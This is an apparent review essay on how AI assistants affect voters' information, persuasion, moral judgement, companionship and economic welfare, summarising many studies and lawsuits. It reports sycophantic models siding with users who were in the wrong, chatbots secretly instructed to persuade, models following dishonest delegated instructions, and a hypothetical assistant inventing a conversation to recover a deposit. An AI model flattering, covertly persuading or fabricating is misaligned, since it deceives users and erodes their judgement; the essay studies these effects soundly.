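Most assistants can now search the web before they reply. Software fetches passages from several pages and adds them to the tenant's question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets an assistant use a page published yesterday, which a model can't do from its training alone. But as Qadri and colleagues point out, the reader still gets a rewritten version of the page.

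They may undervalue a good link. If the answer gives the likely rise in property tax and links to the assessor's table, the tenant can check the figure in a minute, as she could with a footnote. This only works if the page supports the figure and she opens it.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. All six could search the web, yet 29% of the English answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. A model's citation habits had no clear connection with its accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, cited very different numbers and kinds of sources.

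A more thorough fix is to take the answer from a source that somebody maintains. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show American voters information on registration and polling places from a partner, Democracy Works, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. For high-stakes subjects, Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest models that only query and summarise a fixed database that outsiders can audit. This approach suits questions with an official answer, such as where to vote, but not questions of judgment, such as whether the bond is a good idea.

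### Fewer readers at the source

Few people open the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary at the top, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. Without a summary, they clicked a result on 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

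The summaries may not have caused the whole gap. Google produced them for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", and people who ask such questions may need only a one-sentence answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, the immediate loss to websites was moderate. Summaries appeared on about 18% of searches, so websites would have received roughly 7% fewer clicks from Google's results in total. If every search had produced a summary and people had behaved the same way, the loss would have been 40%. The future of publishers therefore depends heavily on how often Google shows summaries, which Google can change.

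Publishers have blamed the summaries for their falling traffic, but the Pew figures cover only clicks from Google, not total visits to any site, so they can't show how much of the fall has other causes. They do show that a site can be cited often without getting many visits from the summaries that cite it. Google's summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but its volunteer editors and most of its donors come from its readers, so it too could suffer if people read its contents elsewhere.

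*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) examined more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products to questions about 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations, national outlets 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%. A local reporter's work on a county race can therefore reach thousands of voters who never see the newspaper's advertisements or pay for a subscription. If this happens often enough, assistants will displace part of the local press they depend on.

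### How often the answers are wrong

Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the non-profit that commissioned the research from a consultancy, Dewey Digital. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or incorrect facts, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Results varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

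McQue (2026) covered the research for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that the researchers had collected some answers through an API, the interface that programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Gardner's organisation replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

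Anthropic's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to other tests. In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues questioned five of their six models through such an interface and warned that voters might see different answers. They rated 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers accurate and complete, against 89% for GPT-5.5. Because the two tests share a weakness, they confirm each other less well than independent tests would, which leaves the comparison by Gardner's organisation as the most direct evidence on the point.

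De la Fuente and colleagues also held the answers to a high standard. About 16% of the English answers got the basic facts right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or another way to prove identity. Another 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. The researchers chose ten states for their recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so they expected more errors than in the country as a whole.

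Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of the answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure includes questionable sources as well as false statements. The error rates in these studies range from 5% to 36% largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as errors, so an average would mean little.

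None of the three studies compared the assistants with voters looking up the same things themselves. That comparison matters because voters can also misread a county website. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, whom NPR consulted, said that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic".

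An assistant's mistakes can be harder to notice than those on a web page. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers relied on information from past elections. Someone who finds an old election notice through a search engine can often see the year on the page, but an assistant may repeat the old deadline without the year.

Assistants gave Spanish speakers less help. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's figures, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The benefit is therefore smallest for some of the people who could gain most from an assistant that explains the rules patiently, namely voters who struggle with official English.

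### Persuasion by argument

An assistant can also try to change a voter's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The newest were the leading models of May 2025, such as GPT-4.5. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The conversations moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

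The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The people in these experiments responded more to arguments than to stories, the reverse of what Postman thought television had done to the public.

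Many of the facts the models gave were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so people were responding to what looked like a good argument, whether or not it was one.

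People outside large companies can also build persuasive AI. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. AI can also influence actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing a petition.

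In these experiments, participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for whatever they liked. For some of the 3,160 participants, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the study.

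Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot measure on the payment, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could have been chance. The chatbot found an opportunity to persuade in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the group never encountered its argument. Participants still rated it as slightly more biased than the unmodified chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

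This finding weakens the fear that a company could quietly sway millions of voters. The effect was small because the chatbot's persuasion was mild, and stronger persuasion would have been easier to notice. But the researchers tested only one issue, and they gave the chatbot written instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also say that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

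Their argument relies partly on how rarely people discuss politics with a chatbot. They cite Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which found that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in a sample week were about elections and voting, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting rose to more than 5% on Election Day. Chatbots therefore have the most chances to influence voters when a small shift in opinion would have the least time to wear off. Most people still wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue, but a biased assistant could mislead them with that information too.

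### Correcting false beliefs

The same technique can also lead people away from falsehoods. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect can't depend entirely on people trusting a machine to be neutral. Velez and colleagues cite a review from November 2026 that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

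The researchers also arranged the conversations in these trials, so the effect in ordinary life is probably smaller. But people may seek out correction more readily than persuasion, since they already ask assistants about doubtful claims. The newsletter Anchor Change describes a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so, in which 43% wanted it for checking facts. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about matters such as voting machines and ballot drop boxes. All six usually refuted the claims in English, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. However, someone who is sure the voting machines are rigged may see no reason to ask an assistant about them.

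### Private answers to public questions

The clearest gain in access is for people who had nobody to ask. Anthropic found that in the midterms, people were much more likely to want Claude's help weighing their options or deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Someone with a lawyer in the family could already ask which judge was any good. Television gave such contests little or no airtime, but an assistant will discuss them for as long as the voter likes. Much of this information is meaningful in Postman's sense.

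Unfortunately, the gain is largest where an assistant has the least information to draw on. A judicial race may have only a few web pages about it, and an interested party may have written most of them. De la Fuente and colleagues cite earlier work by their institute on hostile groups that influenced chatbots by targeting subjects with little authoritative information. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR reported that campaigns now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A voter who finds a campaign's page through a search engine can see whose page it is, which may not be clear from a chatbot's answer.

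NPR also asked five chatbots for voting recommendations in New York races. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, four chatbots listed candidates for a liberal voter and for a conservative one. Telling people which candidates share their views is not obviously wrong, since printed voter guides have long done much the same. But a printed guide, unlike a chatbot's answer, is the same for everyone, so a candidate who thinks it is unfair can say so publicly.

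A false claim in an assistant's reply may reach only one voter, and the candidate it concerns may never hear about it. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on what assistants tell voters. The researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Berinsky warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. If two neighbours get different accounts of a bond measure, each may think the other is lying.

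Audits can replace some of this public checking. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly. Gardner's project is such an audit, and it caught errors that individual voters would probably have missed. But auditors ask standard questions, and the tenant's question may not be among them. Audits may also come late. Gardner published the October results eight days before the election, when voters in some states could no longer register.

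Assistants have probably improved English-speaking voters' access to information, provided that the voters check deadlines with an election office. Their effect on democratic processes is much less certain, because the accuracy tests covered only the assistants' answers, not what voters learned from them or whether they voted. Publishers' losses could also reduce the gain in access over time. If the tenant's local paper stops sending a reporter to council meetings, she may still get a fluent answer about the bond, but more of it will come from the landlords' association.

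## Effects on moral judgement and relationships

The tenant who asks an assistant about a bond measure may also ask whether she was wrong to shout at her landlord, which she can't look up in public records. Postman's fourth criterion, whether a medium enhances or diminishes our moral sense, applies to such questions. An assistant could diminish it by flattering people until they stop noticing their own faults, or by letting them do through a machine what they would be ashamed to do themselves. It could also replace the friends and relatives who would otherwise have comforted them, and sometimes needed comfort in return.

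### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its users or praise them more than they deserve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models and found that they endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post used, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates these tests to March–August 2025 and lists GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models.

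In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, participants wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

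The experiments had no neutral assistant, because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that approving and disapproving assistants had different effects, but not which of the two changed people's judgements. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some of the people who became surer of themselves were presumably right. For example, someone who has spent years apologising to a bully may need to hear that they can stop.

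Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a flattering assistant with a neutral one. In their study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering assistant didn't lead participants to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. This suggests that the disapproving version produced part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

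For three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or use no assistant. By the end, the flattered group was slightly less satisfied with its social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although it spent just as much time with other people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the flattered group that gap was only 0.13. The flattered group's friends presumably listened as well as before, so the assistant seems to have raised the group's standard for listening. Postman worried about this sort of loss, though the effect here was very small.

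People also like being flattered. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the flattering one to continue with. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a reason to make them flatter people, even if nobody at the company wants that.

But developers can reduce flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships, where people argued back more often and Claude had only one side of the story. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test designed to provoke flattery. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, and it says it can't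 be sure that the new training caused the improvement. Still, the difference between the two versions shows that the rate of flattery isn't a fixed property of the technology.

### Asking for the verdict

Some people go further and ask the assistant to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, another Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for people who let the assistant decide what was moral, what to do in personal matters or what was real. Severe cases of the first type, such as a person who trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The rate for all three types, including moderate cases, was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software.

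These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found no transcript in which a person had clearly ended up with a moral judgement that wasn't their own. They did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and who made remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such evidence of people acting against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not return to the assistant to say so, and someone who has fully adopted an assistant's morals would have nothing to regret.

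Sharma and colleagues count a judgement as harmful when it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't fit the person's own values. Postman's criterion is goodness. If a man despises his neighbours and an assistant helps him say so in his own way, this does him considerable harm by Postman's standard, though none by Sharma's. A girl who asks whether it is wrong to read her sister's diary, and accepts that it is, has relied on a machine's judgement and is probably a little better for it. People have always taken such questions to priests and grandmothers, but a grandmother knows the sister too, whereas the assistant knows only what the girl has typed. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, a common fault was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

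Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. The share with moderate or severe potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the researchers don't know why.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also feel less responsible for something a machine does on their behalf. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. When people reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% chose full honesty. The study's preprint,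 *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

The likely reason is that the instruction is vague. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to spell out that a two should become a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about what the machine will do. Managers have long given accountants similarly vague instructions, such as "make the numbers work". When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they didn't always ask a machine to cheat more than they asked a human to.

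An accountant may refuse dishonest instructions, but *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest ones. Warnings against cheating reduced this compliance but usually didn't end it. The language models in the study are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often.

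The sums at stake were small, and people might hesitate more if they could see a victim. But setting the dial resembles the way people use assistants that carry out tasks. Someone who tells an assistant to get back the deposit on a flat sets a goal without specifying the method. If the assistant then invents a conversation with the letting agent, the tenant has told a lie that they didn't write and may not know about.

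### Company

Few people use general-purpose assistants mainly for company. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, according to a 2025 analysis of 1.1 million conversations. But an assistant might affect people's social lives even when they use it for other things.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known early trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. On average, loneliness fell slightly, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer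 each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers didn't control how long people talked, and lonely people may have talked more.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. About 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also met more people face to face. In written answers, some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. The two-week group worked no fewer hours, and their mood didn't change.

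The effect is small, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who were earning a much larger bonus. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who valued it most. Still, the difference in loneliness persisted among those who answered again two weeks after the trial.

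The findings on companion apps, which offer a character to talk to, are more negative but harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of one such app, Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply involved with their chatbots spent less time with people and had lower well-being. The researchers measured involvement and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so losing a friend could have led users to become more involved with a chatbot, rather than the reverse.

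Some trials of AI companions have found no harm, or a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews evidence that companions can ease loneliness for a while, especially for isolated people, although heavy and dependent use can displace human contact.

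For people in distress the benefit can be larger. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. Depressive symptoms among the depressed users fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to an ordinary, unmonitored assistant. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, though it is the real alternative for many people. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

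### Character.AI

Character.AI is the companion app best known for harm to children. Its users talk with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, many of them created by other users. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families brought similar cases. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

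On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy was not clearly a punishment for the deaths. In December the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the bid was over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and the service will continue. Disney bought a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

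The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts and that state regulators were opposing it ahead of a court hearing in December. The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. Few adult users can have considered that their accounts could be sold in a bankruptcy, a risk they wouldn't face by confiding in a friend, even one who gossips.

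### The states against OpenAI

Two days after that bankruptcy filing, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Florida had sued in June. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

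OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and versions of its models suited to a user's age, and said no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

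The states' central accusation is close to what Cheng and colleagues measured. But their experiments were about apologies after ordinary quarrels and don't show that flattery leads people to violence or suicide.

### What a lawsuit can show

A lawsuit can bring out facts that no experiment could. Courts can make a company hand over the full record of a conversation, along with internal messages showing what its staff knew and when. A court can also decide whether a company misled its customers about safety, regardless of how the average user fared.

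Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause harm. Families sue after a death, while a person whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to go to court. There may be many such people. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting suicidal thoughts. Some of them might have recovered anyway, just as some of the people in the lawsuits might have died without a chatbot. A court decides what caused one death, and even a correct verdict may not show how chatbots affect other users.

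Trials, by contrast, can miss rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot did catastrophic harm to one user in 100,000. A trial with 981 participants would almost certainly include none of them, and might correctly report a small average benefit. Among the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had reached by 2025, the same rate would mean 8,000 people harmed. The average benefit and the harms alleged in the lawsuits could therefore both be real. To measure the rate of severe harm, a company would need to search its users' conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, and then find out what happened to those users.

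### Being needed

Suppose two widows on the same street ring each other when they can't sleep. One of them gets an assistant, which is always available and doesn't need her to listen in return. She sleeps better but rings her neighbour less often, so the neighbour gets an assistant too. Each might truthfully tell a researcher that it has helped her, but if one of them fell in the kitchen, nobody would notice that she hadn't rung.

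No trial so far could detect this loss. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants gave up AI individually while their friends kept using it, and the relatives who got the calls about recipes weren't included. Researchers would have to compare whole halls of residence or workplaces, and also question people who don't use assistants. Olken found that villages in Java with more television channels had fewer social groups, which is a reason to try such a comparison.

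The loss might be slight. Friends who get calls at three in the morning are often exhausted, and they may be kinder on the remaining calls if they get fewer. Diaries, novels and telephone helplines have long comforted people without ending friendship, and the flattered participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study saw other people as much as the other participants did.

Much depends on whether being available to others is a habit that needs practice. If it is, people who are rarely asked for help will get worse at giving it, and perhaps less willing, which would be a loss in Postman's "capacity for goodness" even if everyone felt fine. If it isn't, the comfort does other people very little harm. Nobody has measured this for AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues want developers to design assistants that support contact between people, so the widow's assistant might suggest that she ring her neighbour,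 though that would work only while the neighbour still expected such calls.

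## Whether society gains more than it loses

Both widows could truthfully say that their assistants had helped them, and the street could still be worse off. Griffin's third question, whether society gains more than it loses, is about the whole street. To answer it, someone has to decide which gains and losses to count, and whose. Economists have gone furthest in adding them up, and their totals for AI are large.

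### What users would charge to give it up

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant but pays $20 has a surplus of $10 a month. Most people pay nothing for their assistants, so almost everything they gain is surplus. Gross domestic product counts what people spend, so it leaves out nearly all of this gain.

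In August 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published an early estimate of the US consumer surplus from generative AI. Their newspaper article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put it at roughly $97 billion for 2024. In a slide, Collis calculates this by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person was offered one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the pattern of refusals, the researchers estimated that the average user would demand $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 the previous July. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116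 billion in 2025.

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users. The earlier rise from $97 billion to $116 billion also came from having more users, since both totals use the same average valuation of $98.

The average valuation of $124.50 is far from typical. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month in return for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. With valuations capped at $500, that 12% accounts for about $60 of the average, or roughly half of the measured surplus.

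Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people don't always do what they tell a researcher they would. The researchers think their total may be too low, because of the $500 cap and because losing AI for a year might be worse than losing it for twelve separate months. Their count of users covers only Americans aged 18 to 64. It leaves out the retired bus driver who follows an assistant's advice on his drug doses, though he might name a very high price.

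Companies' gains and losses are also missing. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so users seem to have gained far more than the companies took in. But revenue leaves out costs. If a company serves free users at a loss, its investors pay for part of those users' surplus, and a full account would subtract the investors' losses.

### Scientists' hours and hurricane warnings

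Some benefits of AI reach people who never use it, and science is the most promising source of them. The scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work at Google, which sells AI. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the 637 scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

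Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five.

How much society gains from the remaining hours depends on the slowest stage of the work. Patients, for example, don't benefit from a promising hypothesis until a laboratory has tested it. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to build a protein and test it in a living system.

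*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academics, reports that 98% of those who answered a survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of the academics had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the survey probably missed the sceptics. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, which were seldom the slowest part of developing a drug.

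Adding the seven hours to the $183 billion would count some benefits twice, because a scientist who refuses $200 to go without AI for a month is presumably already thinking of those hours. The survey leaves out later effects on other people, such as patients who get a treatment sooner.

Hurricane forecasts show how large that kind of benefit can be. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. A family on the coast gets about an extra day to decide whether to leave, even if it has never used an AI product. Economists call this a spillover, a cost or benefit to others from one person's use of a product.

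But the forecasts come from a specialised weather model, so they are a benefit of AI in general rather than of AI assistants. The two kinds of AI are not entirely separate, however. Codreanu and colleagues find that they complement each other, with scientists using assistants for coding, analysis and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions. An assistant that helped to write the code around a forecasting model should therefore get a small share of the credit for the family's extra day, though the size of that share is unknown.

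### Keeping what one wishes nobody had

Spillovers can also be harmful, so a product can have positive consumer surplus even when its own users would like to abolish it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports this among American college students. Those who used TikTok valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but the value fell to $39 when the researchers asked them to imagine fewer users on campus. Users would pay $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. With non-users included, the average student would pay $43.

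The researchers call this a product market trap. The most common reason students gave for using an app they wished didn't exist was fear of missing out. In their original paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) explain why the usual measure of surplus misses the problem. It takes everyone else's use as given, so it compares having TikTok with being one of the few people without it, rather than comparing a campus that has TikTok with one that doesn't.

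Brynjolfsson and colleagues' question about AI has the same form. A person asked to give up all AI assistants for a month presumably imagines that colleagues, classmates and rivals will keep theirs. Those who turn down $500 to do so may refuse partly to avoid falling behind.

The closest evidence about AI comes from parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in 100 would receive either the subscription or cash, depending on the price they had named, so parents had a reason to answer honestly. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of teenagers used AI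 than when 20% did.

Half of these parents had also read about the loss pupils suffered with GPT Base in the Turkish experiment. Reading this made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered about as much money as the other parents. They were more likely to support a ban: 57% would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that everyone learn as before, compared with 44% of the other parents.

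In further experiments, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI didn't rate it more highly or oppose a ban more. This makes social pressure a likelier explanation than parents taking other families' use of AI as a sign that it was good. Among parents who favoured a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common reason, given by about 20%, was the fear of falling behind.

This is weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok study. The question about a ban was yes-or-no, so it doesn't show how much parents would pay for one, and their answers can't be included in a sum. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits, who had misunderstood how the pricing worked. And a parent can want AI out of schools but be glad to have it at work.

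Much of what people do with assistants should be free of this problem. Help with a tax form is worth the same whether or not the neighbours have it. A trap is more likely where people compete, as with school marks or job applications. If only one applicant polishes her letter with an assistant, she stands out, but if all 200 do, the employer learns less from the letters than before, and no applicant can safely go back to writing her own.

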